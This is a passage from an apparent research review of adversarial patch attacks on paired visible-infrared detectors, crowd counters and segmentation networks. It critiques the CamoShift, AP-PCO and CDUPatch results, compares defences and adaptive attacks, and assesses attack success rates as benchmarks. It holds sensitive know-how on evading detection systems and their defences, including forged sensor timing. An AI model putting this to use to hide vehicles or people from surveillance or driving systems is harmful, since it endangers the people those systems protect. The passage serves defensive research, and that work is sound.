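Camouflage weakens the attack by 8.9 points, presumably because colours close to the vehicle's own leave less contrast. Displacement then adds 16 points, which Zhu and colleagues take as proof that CamoShift works mainly by breaking the match between the visible and infrared images. However, the version with displacement is only 7.1 points better than the uncamouflaged patch with an adapter. The table also has no row for displacement without a patch, or for a patch with a random displacement. These rows could show whether the patch still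 matters once the target has moved, and whether the network that chooses the offset is useful.

The balancing loss improves both scores, raising SSIM from 0.923 to 0.975. As long as both losses are positive, the formula can at most double the weight of one relative to the other. Such a large gain from a modest adjustment suggests that the fixed weights it replaced were poorly chosen, and better fixed weights might have done as well.

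Transfer results on DroneVehicle look unusually strong. The table gives Strict-ASR in per cent.

| Detector attacked | Patch from YOLOv8 | Patch from C2Former | Patch from COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 88.86 | 82.78 | 78.44 |
| C2Former | 90.61 | 91.26 | 86.96 |
| COMO | 59.26 | 63.95 | 64.23 |

The attack's success depends far more on the detector under attack than on the one used to optimise the patch. Patches optimised on C2Former are almost as effective against COMO as patches optimised on COMO itself. Zhu and colleagues plausibly conclude that the detectors share a weakness. But the displacement is an edit to the test images, so it affects every detector regardless of which one the patch was optimised on. These results therefore can't show how well the printed pattern transfers by itself.

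Zhu and colleagues also claim that CamoShift's gains are particularly large on fusion models that rely heavily on alignment. The results support this for C2Former but not for COMO. In all four datasets, CamoShift's lead in success rate over the best competing attack was largest on C2Former and smallest on COMO, though on DroneVehicle its lead on YOLOv8 was nearly as large as on C2Former.

### Misalignment without a patch

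Studies of ordinary camera misalignment partly fill the gap in the ablation. In *Weakly Aligned Cross-Modal Learning for Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2019) kept the thermal images of the KAIST pedestrian dataset fixed and shifted the colour images by up to six pixels along each axis. With no adversarial patch present, the worst shift raised the miss rate of their mid-level fusion detector from 15.18 to 25.10 per cent. A one-pixel shift in one direction lowered it to 14.68 per cent, so the original images weren't perfectly aligned.

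COMO's design helps explain why larger shifts could be worse. It lets the two images interact at its coarsest feature level, because a fixed offset matters less to large cells. Liu and colleagues express this as the area that two cells of width w and height h share after an offset:

shared area = |w − Δx| · |h − Δy|

With an offset of 5 pixels on both axes, cells 8 pixels wide overlap by only 14 per cent of their area, while cells 32 pixels wide overlap by 71 per cent. With an offset of 24 pixels on both axes, the 32-pixel cells overlap by only 6 per cent.

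Training data also seldom contains such shifts. *Bridging Severe Cross-Modal Misalignment* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most offsets in DroneVehicle are between 1 and 5 pixels and that repeated downsampling makes them almost disappear. A detector trained on these images may therefore never learn to handle a large offset. *Efficient RGB-T Object Detection via Sparse Cross-Modality Fusion* (2026) reports that shifts harmed both fusion detectors it tested, but that adding shifted images to one detector's training data reduced the harm.

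Misalignment did much less harm in a drone-detection test in *LER-YOLO* (Hou, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Shifting the visible image by 40 pixels lowered a fused detector's AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 only from 87.8 to 85.8 per cent, still above the 81.2 per cent of an infrared-only detector. The fused detector had a module that realigns visible features with infrared ones, and the infrared images and reference boxes stayed in place, so it could still rely on infrared. CamoShift moves the infrared target instead, which may do more harm to a detector that relies on infrared.

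*From Words to Wavelengths* (2025) shifted infrared driving images by up to 100 pixels in both training and testing. All three fusion methods it compared got worse, but adding the visible and infrared features together was the most robust.

Realigning the whole image wouldn't undo CamoShift's displacement, because only one object has moved. Ming and colleagues, who include two of CamoShift's researchers, built a detector that copes with offsets of tens to hundreds of pixels, but it estimates a single transformation for the entire image. Zhang and colleagues built one in 2019 that predicts a separate shift for each candidate region, so Zhu and colleagues are wrong to suggest that existing detectors all apply one transformation to the whole image. The 2019 detector would have been a good target for CamoShift, since it could in principle follow a single displaced car. *C²Former* (Yuan and Wei,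 2023) also aligns features more flexibly, using attention to learn relationships between visible and infrared features, but this evidently gave the detector little protection.

### How well the disguise scores

Inside the patched region, Zhu and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.9745 and an LPIPS of 0.0648 for CamoShift, compared with 0.9464 and 0.0920 for CDUPatch. (A lower LPIPS means a closer match.)

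The comparison favours CamoShift because its loss includes both scores, whereas CDUPatch's training uses neither. The ablation gives another reason for doubt, because the basic patch, with no camouflage, had an SSIM of 0.972, almost the same as the finished version.

A test of four camouflage styles suggests that SSIM is barely affected by whether a pattern suits a vehicle. A floral pattern scored 0.9734 and a rust texture 0.9738, though most people would presumably find flowers on a truck stranger than rust. Success rates were also nearly equal, at 65.28 to 66.21 per cent. Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that an attacker could adapt the patch to different surroundings, but they report no human judgements of how natural it looks.

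### An edit that no patch can make

The most serious objection to CamoShift is that it moves the vehicle by editing the infrared image. The patch equation leaves everything outside the mask unchanged, but CamoShift's software erases the whole vehicle, including the parts the patch doesn't cover, and pastes it over pixels that showed road. Nothing attached to a car can make a thermal camera record the car somewhere else. The attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the detector, and anyone able to do that could erase the vehicle from both the visible and infrared images.

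Zhu and colleagues reply that the displacement models a mismatch that occurs naturally in moving scenes when the two cameras differ in exposure time, frame rate or sensor readout. Such mismatches do occur. Both Liu and colleagues and Hou and colleagues mention differences in capture time as a cause of offsets, and *3M-TI* (2025), a paper on multi-camera thermal imaging, attributes the size of the offsets to the object's motion and the delay between captures.

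If a car 4.5 metres long covers 64 pixels, an offset of 24 pixels corresponds to about 1.7 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels that far in about 0.12 seconds, or three to four frames at 30 frames per second. A delay of 10 milliseconds would move it by only about 2 pixels. The largest displacements therefore need badly synchronised cameras, not just small differences in exposure.

Measured offsets also tend to be smaller. Liu and colleagues found that up to 35 per cent of DroneVehicle's labels were offset, over 90 per cent of them by 1 to 5 pixels, so at most about 3.5 per cent of all labels were off by more than 5 pixels. Calibration errors in production camera pairs are typically well within 10 pixels, according to *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026). *Weakly Aligned Feature Fusion for Multi-modal Object Detection*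 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that vibration, temperature changes and ageing hardware can disturb the alignment further. However, these would normally shift neighbouring objects together rather than one car alone.

An attacker with a patch doesn't control the mismatch, even where it is large. A timing difference would not displace a parked car if the cameras were still, and it would shift a moving car along its direction of travel by an amount that depends on the car's speed. CamoShift's network, however, sets the offset for each target. A fairer test would draw offsets at random from real image pairs, much as EOT draws random rotations, and let the attacker optimise only the patch. Success would then probably be closer to the 44.2 per cent of the camouflaged patch without displacement than to the 60.2 per cent with it, because most targets would hardly move. The final 64.2 per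 cent measures how COMO performs under a patch and a deliberately harmful misalignment together, which is a useful stress test but not an estimate of what a patch could do on a real vehicle.

Attackers can control timing if they break into the system. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) studied vehicles that combine cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Their attacker interferes with the vehicle's clock synchronisation, forges timestamps or impersonates a sensor in the software that passes data between components. Without a patch, delaying the LiDAR data by one frame lowered car-detection accuracy by up to 88.5 per cent.

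## Defences tested against two-camera patches

Better-synchronised cameras would prevent most displacements like those CamoShift simulates, but they would not stop a patch that appears in the same place in both images. A defence against the patch itself has to change the input, the network or the way the system compares its two images. Few studies have measured how well such defences work. Li and colleagues tried three standard defences on one crowd counter, and Zhu and colleagues tried three on one detector.

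### Filtering the input

A filter alters an image before the network processes it, to destroy the patch's pattern but keep the objects. A *median filter* replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a row of pixels with values 50, 52, 200, 51 and 53, a filter three pixels wide turns the 200 into 52, but it would leave three neighbouring 200s unchanged. JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks and stores their fine detail coarsely.

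Both filters should work well against AP-PCO's disc, because its colours alternate from one pixel to the next. The table gives the counting errors of BL+IADM.

| Input | GAME(0) | GAME(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 13.70 | 28.64 |
| Patch, no defence | 40.55 | 63.68 |
| Patch, JPEG compression | 30.08 | 52.70 |
| Patch, median filter | 30.22 | 54.38 |

JPEG compression and a median filter each removed nearly 40 per cent of the error that the patch had added to GAME(0), which measures error in the total count. Li and colleagues conclude that neither filter works. This understates their effect, although the network's average error was still more than twice its error on clean images. The filters corrected the density map less well than the total count. On GAME(3), which adds up the errors in 64 cells, JPEG compression removed 31 per cent of the added error and the median filter 27 per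 cent.

Li and colleagues don't report how the filters affect clean images. Both filters could blur small, distant people, so some of the remaining error may come from the filtering rather than the patch.

A simpler patch might also get around the two filters. Without any defence, a single-colour disc with twice the radius raised GAME(0) to 34.15, more than AP-PCO's ten-colour disc did after filtering. Neither filter would change the inside of a plain disc much, so an attacker who expected a filter could use a larger plain disc instead of a fine pattern.

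Filters have even less to remove from CamoShift. Zhu and colleagues tested it on DroneVehicle with YOLOv8 and measured a Strict-ASR of 78.4 per cent without a defence. Feature denoising, which usually means smoothing the network's internal feature maps, lowered this to 73.3 per cent, and input purification, which usually reconstructs a cleaner version of the image, lowered it to 74.5 per cent. The weak results make sense, since the optimisation penalises roughness in the patch and the displaced infrared target is a real picture of a vehicle, which does not resemble the noise that filters remove.

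### Finding and removing the patch

Another defence locates the patch, cuts it out and fills the gap with plausible content. With an image pair, software that finds the patch in one image can remove the same region from the other, so the attacker has to hide the patch in both. AP-PCO's disc is faint in infrared, but its bright visible version would reveal where it is. Clothing hides HOTCOLD's blocks from a colour camera but not from a thermal one. If the two images don't line up exactly, the removed region needs a margin.

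Removing a patch from an image can't restore what the patch covers. If a disc-shaped patch hides ten people and the software fills the gap with pavement, the count is still ten too low. If the patch is on a small vehicle, filling the gap with road could hide the vehicle from the detector, as the attacker intended.

Tests on infrared images alone suggest that a defence works better when it is given the patch's location. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, a universal patch made an infrared vision-language model misclassify people 94.33 per cent of the time. Image repair reduced this to 45.33 per cent without the patch's location and to 24.67 per cent with it.

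A system could also raise an alarm without trying to repair the image. Li and colleagues tested an anomaly detector that caught 22 per cent of AP-PCO's attacks, but it measures the squared difference between the crowd counter's predicted density map and the true annotation, which a deployed system doesn't have. The result is weak evidence about practical detection, especially without a false-alarm rate.

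### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* adds attacked examples with correct labels to the training data. For an image pair, both images should contain the attack, or the network may learn to rely on the clean one. The infrared examples should also be physically possible. Hu and colleagues cite work that uses a model of thermal radiation to guide adversarial training of infrared detectors, and two-camera training could take a similar approach.

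Adversarial training was the most effective of the three defences against CamoShift, lowering Strict-ASR from 78.4 to 52.1 per cent, but the attack still worked on more than half of the targets. The main text of the CamoShift paper doesn't describe the training examples, so it is unclear whether the training made the detector more robust to the patch, the displacement or both.

The defences were probably tested against a weaker attack than they could have been. The undefended figure matches the result for a patch optimised on COMO and transferred to YOLOv8, whereas a patch optimised on YOLOv8 itself reached 88.86 per cent.

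### Fusion networks built to tolerate attacks

*PAIF* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an early defence designed specifically for visible-infrared input. The system fuses the visible and infrared images into one, which a segmentation network then labels. The fusion network has to combine the useful content of both images and remove the attacker's changes.

They first compared the building blocks of fusion networks. The most robust way of merging features was an adaptive average, which uses learned weights to set how much each image contributes at each position. Taking the larger of the two features was less robust, probably because an attacker who inflates one feature controls the maximum, while an adaptive average can give that feature less weight. Reweighting helps less against a two-camera patch, which can corrupt both features at the same position.

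An automated search then chose the network's layers from the more robust types. Liu and colleagues first trained the fusion network on attacks of three strengths, then trained it together with the segmentation network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. A limit, ε, caps the total change to each pixel. With ε at 8 grey levels out of 255, each of the five steps moves a pixel by 2 levels, so a pixel that starts at 100 and rises at every step stops at 108 instead of reaching 110.

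The table gives mIoU on the MF dataset for three ways of training the same network, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 56.5 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| Standard adversarial training | 50.7 | 32.8 | 26.7 |
| PAIF's training | 51.8 | 36.1 | 31.4 |

Most of PAIF's protection comes from standard adversarial training, which adds 14.9 points at ε = 4/255. PAIF's extra preparation adds another 3.3. Training for robustness lowers the score on clean images by 4.7 points. The paper's main comparison obscures this drop because it lists a clean score of 56.5 beside attacked scores of 36.1 and 31.4, which come from a differently trained version. The "15.3%" gain in the abstract is relative, and equals a lead of 4.8 points over the best competing fusion method, which scored 31.3 at ε = 4/255.

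Liu and colleagues also tested three segmentation networks that merge features instead of producing a fused image. After standard adversarial training, these scored 11.8 to 18.6 per cent at ε = 4/255. PAIF's network scored 32.8 per cent with the same kind of training, so its advantage doesn't depend on its special preparation. This is reasonable evidence that fusing images before segmentation helps, at least against noise.

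None of these tests used a patch. Noise at ε = 8/255 has a mean squared difference of at most 64, while AP-PCO's toned-down infrared disc had one of about 30 on SGFNet. The disc is the smaller change by that measure, but it changes pixels by about 43 levels in less than 2 per cent of the image. A network that has learned to ignore small changes across the whole image may still be vulnerable to a large change in one place.

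*A2RNet* (2024) continued this line of work with another fusion network that uses adversarial training to resist attacks. It reports better detection and segmentation under attack than the fusion methods it was compared with, and notes that PAIF can withstand certain levels of attack. *AD-SRF* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker network against a defender network. The attacker learns faint changes that ruin segmentation, and the defender learns a faint correction that restores it. The paper aims to improve segmentation of ordinary images, and contrasts this with *A2RNet*'s aim of resisting malicious attacks.

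### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence may stop an existing patch but fail against one made with the defence in mind. An *adaptive attack* tests for this by including the defence in the optimisation. In the EOT formula, the attacker would

minimise over P the average, over random τ, of L(D(τ(P)))

where D is the defence. If D is a median filter, a pattern that the filter erases no longer lowers the loss, so the search moves towards patterns that survive it. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which gives no useful gradient, but a white-box attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation.

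AP-PCO would not need such an approximation because it uses only the network's outputs. An attacker who queried a system with a built-in filter would automatically optimise the patch with the filter in place, perhaps without knowing it was there. Li and colleagues applied the filters to patches that had been optimised without them, so the reduction of nearly 40 per cent that they reported is probably close to the best case for the defender.

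*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* reports the clearest adaptive test. Adversarial training cut the original infrared patch's success rate from 94.33 to 15.33 per cent, but a new patch optimised against the hardened model succeeded 78 per cent of the time. The training used random variations of one patch and updated only a small set of added weights, so broader training might have held up better.

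Li and colleagues ran no adaptive attack, and Zhu and colleagues describe none in their main text. If hardened detectors behave like that infrared model, the reduction in Strict-ASR to 52.1 per cent could be largely temporary. PAIF's formula computes the noise through both the fusion and segmentation networks, which would make its test adaptive for noise, but a five-step attack is fairly weak.

### Checking that the two images agree

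A system with two cameras can compare their outputs, most simply by running a separate detector on each image and raising an alarm if only one detector reports an object. Hu and colleagues suggest similar output-consistency checks for infrared vision-language models but don't test any.

This check can catch a patch that fools only one camera. Paired detectors that accept a bounding box from either camera would report the target anyway, so the check would only add a warning. It would be more useful alongside a fused model, which doesn't produce a separate infrared box.

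A check that compares the visible and infrared detectors' outputs raises no alarm when one patch makes both miss the same person. The unified aerogel patch did this in 73.33 per cent of image pairs against YOLOv3. If the two YOLOv5 detectors failed independently against CDUPatch on MSDrone, both would miss 51 per cent of vehicles, and the check would flag only the 41 per cent that one detector missed and the other found.

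Ordinary scenes also produce disagreements. The DroneVehicle annotators marked 38,307 more cars in the infrared images than in the visible ones, so at least about 9 per cent of the infrared car boxes had no match in the visible images. A check that treated every mismatch as an attack would raise constant false alarms at night, but loosening it then would make it easier to evade when infrared matters most.

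A more ambitious check could test whether a region's colours and infrared brightness are physically compatible. It might catch AP-PCO's digital patches, whose white areas are brightest in infrared even where sunlight should make black areas warmer. It would be less useful against printed or built patches, because a real object's visible and infrared images are always physically compatible, however harmful its pattern is.

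CamoShift should be easier to detect because it is designed to create a mismatch between the two images. Its loss reduces the similarity between visible and infrared features at the target's original position, which a feature comparison could measure. Separate detectors might also report the same car in two places. A matching distance of 50 pixels, as in the drone-detection system described earlier, would merge boxes 24 pixels apart, so the check needs a tighter limit. It could also compare neighbouring objects. If one parked car's position differs between the two images but the cars beside it are aligned, ordinary camera misalignment is an unlikely cause.

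### Certified defences

The defences above can fail against an untested pattern. A *certified defence* instead proves that no pattern within a region of a given size can change a particular output.

One method classifies an image many times, showing the network only a narrow vertical strip each time, and takes a vote. Suppose an image is 640 pixels wide and a 20-pixel-wide strip starts at each column, wrapping around the edge, which gives 640 votes. A patch 80 pixels wide touches at most 80 + 20 − 1 = 99 strips, so it can change at most 99 votes. If "car" has 400 votes and "truck" has 150, the worst possible patch leaves "car" with 301 and "truck" with 249, so the answer is certified against every patch of that width, including adaptive ones.

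The same argument works for an image pair if each vote uses matching strips from both images. A patch that changes both images still touches only 99 pairs of strips, so the attacker gains no extra votes by altering them together. Misalignment weakens the guarantee. If the patch appears 24 pixels further right in the infrared image, it can affect 123 votes, which would leave "car" ahead by only 277 to 273.

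The guarantee requires a lot of computation, with 640 network runs per pair in this example, and each strip shows little of the scene. Voting on one label suits classification better than detection or counting, which need other rules. The 2021 paper that introduced APAM proposed a certified defence for crowd counters, but Li and colleagues did not include it in their defence tests.

A certificate also covers only attacks confined to the region it was calculated for. Li and colleagues cite DorPatch (2024), which spreads several patches across an image to evade certified defences, and the aerogel attack placed two patches on each person. CamoShift changes infrared pixels outside the patch, so a certificate calculated for the patch's area alone would not apply to it.

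## What these attacks measure when they are used as robustness benchmarks

An attack finds a patch that changes a model's output, whereas a certificate proves that no patch of a given size can do so. Some researchers also offer their attack as a standard test for other people's models. Li and colleagues describe AP-PCO as a "practical benchmark", and Huang and colleagues claim that MEC-Patch sets a new benchmark for security tests grounded in physics. To work as a benchmark, an attack has to give roughly the same number whenever two teams run it on the same model, and the published results don't yet meet this standard.

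### What a benchmark has to fix

Two studies can attack different detectors under the same model name. Long and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv8 until it scored over 90 per cent mAP on DroneVehicle, whereas the YOLOv8 that Zhu and colleagues attacked had a clean mAP50 of 84.09. The weaker detector is probably easier to fool. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking networks that used their official published weights.

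Success rates are comparable only if they are also measured on the same images. Wei and colleagues picked 120 of the 1,220 LLVIP test images, choosing ones on which the target detector did well. This is reasonable, because an attack can't hide a person the detector has already missed, but the success rate then describes only those images. With only 120 image pairs, a success rate of 73.33 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 65 to 81 per cent. The gaps they report between YOLOv5 (71.67 per cent), RetinaNet (68.33) and EfficientDet (67.50) could therefore easily be due to chance.

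Patch size also affects the success rate, so two attacks are comparable only under the same size limit. When Wei and colleagues reduced the radius of the starting circle from 15 pixels to 10, their attack's success rate fell from 73.33 to 66.67 per cent. Huang and colleagues varied MEC-Patch's area from 10 to 50 per cent of the vehicle. Its success rate passed 70 per cent on every dataset at an area of 30 per cent, and approached 100 per cent on LLVIP at an area of 50 per cent.

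A benchmark must state what the attacker can see, how many attempts the attacker gets, which untrained patches serve as controls, and what counts as a success.

### Six attacks side by side

The table compares six attacks on these points. The last column records what each paper's abstract or introduction announces.

| Attack | Target | Attacker's access | Patch made for | Test | Control | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
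| Unified patch | Paired detectors | Output queries | One image pair | Digital and physical | Plain shapes | Link |
| TOUAP | Paired detectors | Output queries | One image pair | Digital and physical | No random patch | None |
| CDUPatch | Paired detectors | White-box, transfer | Many images | Digital and physical | Random patch, plain boards | Dataset only |
| AP-PCO | Fused networks | Output queries | One image pair | Digital; physical examples without scores | Random patch | None |
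| MEC-Patch | Paired detectors | Output queries, transfer | Many images | Digital and simulated scenes | Random patch | None |
| CamoShift | Two fused detectors and YOLOv8 | White-box, transfer | Apparently one dataset, with a new offset for each target | Digital | Random patch | Promised |

None of the six attacks combines a fused model, a patch that works on many images and a measured physical test. The older multispectral coating of Kim and colleagues comes closest, but they give no overall physical success rate for it.

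Success rates for patches made for one image pair are not comparable with those for universal patches. TOUAP could achieve a 90 per cent success rate even if the rate for any single TOUAP patch were much lower.

### What counts as a success

Papers also use "attack success rate" for several different quantities. Long and colleagues define it as

ASR = (N_clean − N_patch) / N_clean

where N_clean and N_patch are the numbers of objects detected before and after the attack. Suppose a detector finds 200 vehicles in clean images and 80 after the attack. The success rate is (200 − 80) / 200, or 60 per cent.

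If the patches also make the detector report 20 vehicles that don't exist, N_patch rises to 100 and the success rate falls to 50 per cent, even though the attack has hidden the same vehicles and caused 20 more errors. With 120 false detections the rate would be zero, and with more it would be negative. This wouldn't happen if Long and colleagues counted only boxes that matched real vehicles, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

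A per-target definition counts the vehicles that the detector no longer finds. In this example the detector misses 120 of 200 vehicles, so the rate is 60 per cent regardless of false detections. Zhu and colleagues count this way, and for their Strict-ASR they also check the position they moved the infrared target to. Huang and colleagues also count a vehicle with the wrong label as a success. If the detector labelled 15 of the 80 remaining cars as buses, their rate would be 135 out of 200, or 67.5 per cent. The same outcome can therefore give a rate of 50, 60 or 67.5 per cent, depending on the definition.

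Two cameras add another choice. Wei and colleagues and Hu and Shi state the same goal for their attacks:

max(f_vis, f_inf) < δ

Here f_vis and f_inf are the two detectors' confidence scores for the target, and δ is the reporting threshold. The larger score must fall below δ, so both detectors must miss the target. Long and colleagues instead averaged the two detectors' success rates, at least in the results that also report each rate separately.

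Suppose again that there are 200 vehicles. The visible detector misses 120, the infrared detector misses 140, and both miss 90. The average rate is (60 + 70) / 2 = 65 per cent, but the joint rate is 90 / 200 = 45 per cent. An attack that always fooled the visible detector and never the infrared one would have an average rate of 50 per cent and a joint rate of zero.

Averaging scores across detectors may have distorted a comparison in the CDUPatch paper. On DroneVehicle with YOLOv8, the printed pattern of Thys and colleagues, which Long and colleagues describe as optimised only for visible images, scored 21.8 per cent, and TOUAP scored 21.0. If these figures are also averages, the visible-light pattern's entire score could have come from one detector, in which case TOUAP would be far ahead on the joint rate.

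An attack's success rate can also depend on whether it counts targets the detector had already missed. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 people in clean images and a patch hides 27 of those 90. The success rate is 30 per cent among the people it had found, but 37 per cent if the ten it had already missed count as successes. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing images in which the detector found every target before the patch was added. The printed formula for Strict-ASR has no such condition. But Zhu and colleagues probably excluded most targets that the detector had already missed, because a random patch scored only 2.21 per cent on M3FD with C2Former, whose clean mAP50 was 70.37.

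Papers use different confidence thresholds, and a higher threshold makes the attack easier. Long and colleagues used 0.5 in their main tests, while Wei and colleagues used 0.7 in their physical tests. CamoShift's Strict-ASR on DroneVehicle with COMO stayed above 56 per cent even at a threshold of 0.3.

### The same attack in different papers

These differences show up when two teams test the same attack. The table gives success rates against YOLOv8, in per cent, from Long and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues.

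| Attack | DroneVehicle, Long | DroneVehicle, Zhu | LLVIP, Long | LLVIP, Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 2.4 | 4.76 | 9.3 | 4.02 |
| TOUAP | 21.0 | 34.07 | 27.5 | 20.40 |
| Unified patch | 33.7 | 51.20 | 40.3 | 23.63 |
| CDUPatch | 57.5 | 51.64 | 63.0 | 18.07 |

On DroneVehicle, CDUPatch outperforms the unified patch by almost 24 points in one paper and by less than half a point in the other. On LLVIP, Long and colleagues, who designed CDUPatch, rank it the strongest of the three two-camera attacks, while Zhu and colleagues rank it the weakest.

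Huang and colleagues almost certainly took their results for competing attacks from Long and colleagues instead of running a third independent test. Their table covers four of these attacks (a random patch, TOUAP, the unified patch and CDUPatch) on three datasets and four detectors that Long and colleagues had also used, and all 48 values match to the decimal. Even the random-patch results match, which would be nearly impossible if Huang and colleagues had generated new patches and trained their own detectors.

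The YOLOv11 column supports this, because Long and colleagues didn't test that detector and its cells for TOUAP and CDUPatch are empty. The cells for the random patch and the unified patch are filled, so Huang and colleagues must have run at least those two themselves. Reusing published numbers is common, but here it means that the two papers together contain only one measurement of CDUPatch.

Zhu and colleagues probably report a much lower score for CDUPatch on DroneVehicle than Long and colleagues do because they optimised every patch on COMO and then transferred it to YOLOv8, whereas Long and colleagues optimised CDUPatch on YOLOv8 directly. In its own paper, CDUPatch succeeded 45 to 49 per cent of the time when transferred to YOLOv8 from other detectors, so Zhu and colleagues' figure of 51.64 per cent is about what one would expect.

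Transfer should weaken an attack, so it can't explain the other changes on DroneVehicle, where the unified patch gained 17.5 points and TOUAP gained 13. The weaker YOLOv8 and the switch from counting detections to checking each target may each account for some of these gains. The adaptation of the attacks could matter even more. Both shape attacks normally search for a new outline for every image pair. Keeping this search would give much higher rates than making a single shape for the whole dataset, and neither paper's main text explains which method it used.

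Transfer doesn't account for the LLVIP gap either. Even with full access to the COMO detector, CDUPatch succeeded only 24.29 per cent of the time, far below 63, perhaps because the two teams attacked different objects. Long and colleagues list LLVIP among their vehicle benchmarks and report that they patched every vehicle, but the dataset's labels mark pedestrians. Zhu and colleagues trained their detectors on each dataset, so their LLVIP targets were presumably people.

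CDUPatch is a universal patch, so it can be shared as an ordinary image file. If Long and colleagues published it with their detector weights, any other team could paste it onto the same vehicles and check the result within hours.

### What a success or a failure proves

Suppose that V is the true share of targets for which some permitted patch would make the model fail. Nobody can compute V directly, because there are too many possible patches. An attack that succeeds on a share A of the targets shows that

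V ≥ A

on the images tested. A high success rate is strong evidence of weakness, but a low one leaves open whether the model is robust or the attack is poor.

On DroneVehicle, DPatch succeeded 5.29 per cent of the time against YOLOv8, 5.85 per cent against C2Former and 5.34 per cent against COMO. All three detectors would have looked robust in a benchmark that used only DPatch, but CDUPatch succeeded against each of them more than half the time.

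A single strong attack isn't enough to rank models either. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of three attacks from the same experiment.

| Attack | YOLOv8 | C2Former | COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCam, adapted | 43.39 | 60.15 | 53.74 |
| Unified patch | 51.20 | 41.08 | 39.06 |
| HOTCOLD, adapted | 47.21 | 59.37 | 62.70 |

The three detectors rank differently under each attack. YOLOv8 looks the most robust under AdvCam and HOTCOLD but the least robust under the unified patch. COMO looks the most robust under the unified patch and the least robust under HOTCOLD. The comparison is also biased against COMO because the team optimised all the patches on it.

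A fairer benchmark would optimise several attacks separately on each model and report the strongest. Counting a target as vulnerable if any attack hides it would be better still. If one attack hides cars 1 to 50 out of 100 and another hides cars 41 to 90, each succeeds half the time, but 90 cars are vulnerable to at least one. The published totals don't show how much the attacks overlap.

Wei and colleagues tested two defences against the unified patch. Spatial smoothing lowered its success rate from 73.33 to 64.17 per cent, and adversarial training lowered it to 50 per cent. They don't say whether they searched for new patches against the defended detectors. If they only retested existing patches, 50 per cent is a lower limit on how often attacks can fool the adversarially trained detector, and a patch optimised against that detector might well succeed more often.

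A successful attack is evidence about V only if it follows the rules under which V is defined. CamoShift moves the whole infrared target, which no patch can do, so its results don't bound a detector's weakness to patches. Similarly, success with a digital patch that has impossible infrared values doesn't show that a printed one would work.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Attacks that query a model's outputs need very different numbers of attempts. TOUAP used 43.38 queries per image on average. The unified patch attack tries up to about 6,000 shapes for each image pair, stopping as soon as one succeeds, so the 120 test pairs could take up to about 720,000 attempts.

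MEC-Patch spends its effort in advance. Its search runs 60 candidates for 80 generations, and tests each in five scenes with three spatial arrangements per scene:

60 × 80 × 5 × 3 = 72,000

One patch requires 72,000 image pairs, and the attacker can then use it on any number of vehicles without further queries. AP-PCO also needs correct labels for segmentation, and its total number of queries is unknown.

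The query budget affects the success rate. When Wei and colleagues raised the population from 20 to 30, success rose by 6.66 points, and a further increase to 60 added 2.5. A success rate reported without a query limit therefore partly reflects how many queries the attacker made. A benchmark could report success after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. A model that resists 100 queries but not 10,000 might be adequately protected in a system that limits access, but poorly protected if the attacker has a copy of the model. White-box attacks need a separate category because one gradient provides far more information than one confidence score.

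### Covering the target

Any patch hides part of an object, so some of an attack's success does not come from the patch's pattern. This share can be estimated by putting a random patch of the same size in the same place, and the estimates vary a lot. Against YOLOv8, Zhu and colleagues' random patch succeeded 4.76 per cent of the time on DroneVehicle but 17.56 per cent on VEDAI, another set of aerial vehicle images. On the segmentation network OpenRess, a random patch did nearly as much damage as the attack patch.

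Subtracting the success rate of a random patch from that of an attack can change a conclusion. TOUAP beat the random patch by 29.3 percentage points on DroneVehicle and 27.8 on VEDAI, so its optimised pattern contributed about the same on both. Its raw success rates, 34.07 per cent on DroneVehicle and 45.33 per cent on VEDAI, make it look considerably stronger on VEDAI.

For attacks that search anew on each image, one random patch is too weak a control. Suppose that a random patch hides a given target 2 per cent of the time and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 random patches works is

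1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

so an attacker with no optimisation at all could report a success rate of 87 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because some targets resist every random patch, and the true figure would be lower. But an attack that keeps the best of several thousand tries should have to beat the best of several thousand random ones. Chen and colleagues ran a control of this kind for CFGPatch, and it achieved at least 80 per cent of the full attack's success.

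A control patch also has to match the attack's position. If a search moves the attack patch to the densest part of a crowd or the middle of a car roof, but the control is placed at random, the comparison mixes the effect of the pattern with the effect of covering something important. The most informative control would keep the optimised outline and position and scramble only the colours.

### Digital and physical rates

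Of these six teams, only Wei and colleagues report a joint success rate from real recordings. Their front-view rate nearly matches their digital rate, but this offers limited reassurance because the percentages measure different things. The digital rate is a share of image pairs, each with its own patch, while the physical rate is a share of video frames that show a person in almost the same pose. A patch that always worked on one pedestrian and never on another would give a physical rate of 100 per cent or zero, depending on whom the team filmed.

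Hu and Shi give physical rates only for each detector separately. Long and colleagues mostly give working ranges, except in CDUPatch's comparison with plain boards, where the optimised board scored 71.5 per cent in visible images and 75.6 per cent in infrared. Both numbers also appear in the digital results for YOLOv5 on MSDrone, the first as the overall success rate and the second as the rate at a confidence threshold of 0.7. This may be a coincidence, but it is hard to rule out a mix-up without a frame count for the physical test.

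The other three attacks have no physical rate to compare with the digital one. Their scores can still reveal weaknesses in how a network processes image files, and a developer might reasonably use them to choose between two networks. But they don't measure how often a patched car would evade detection by a real pair of cameras.

### Shared tests

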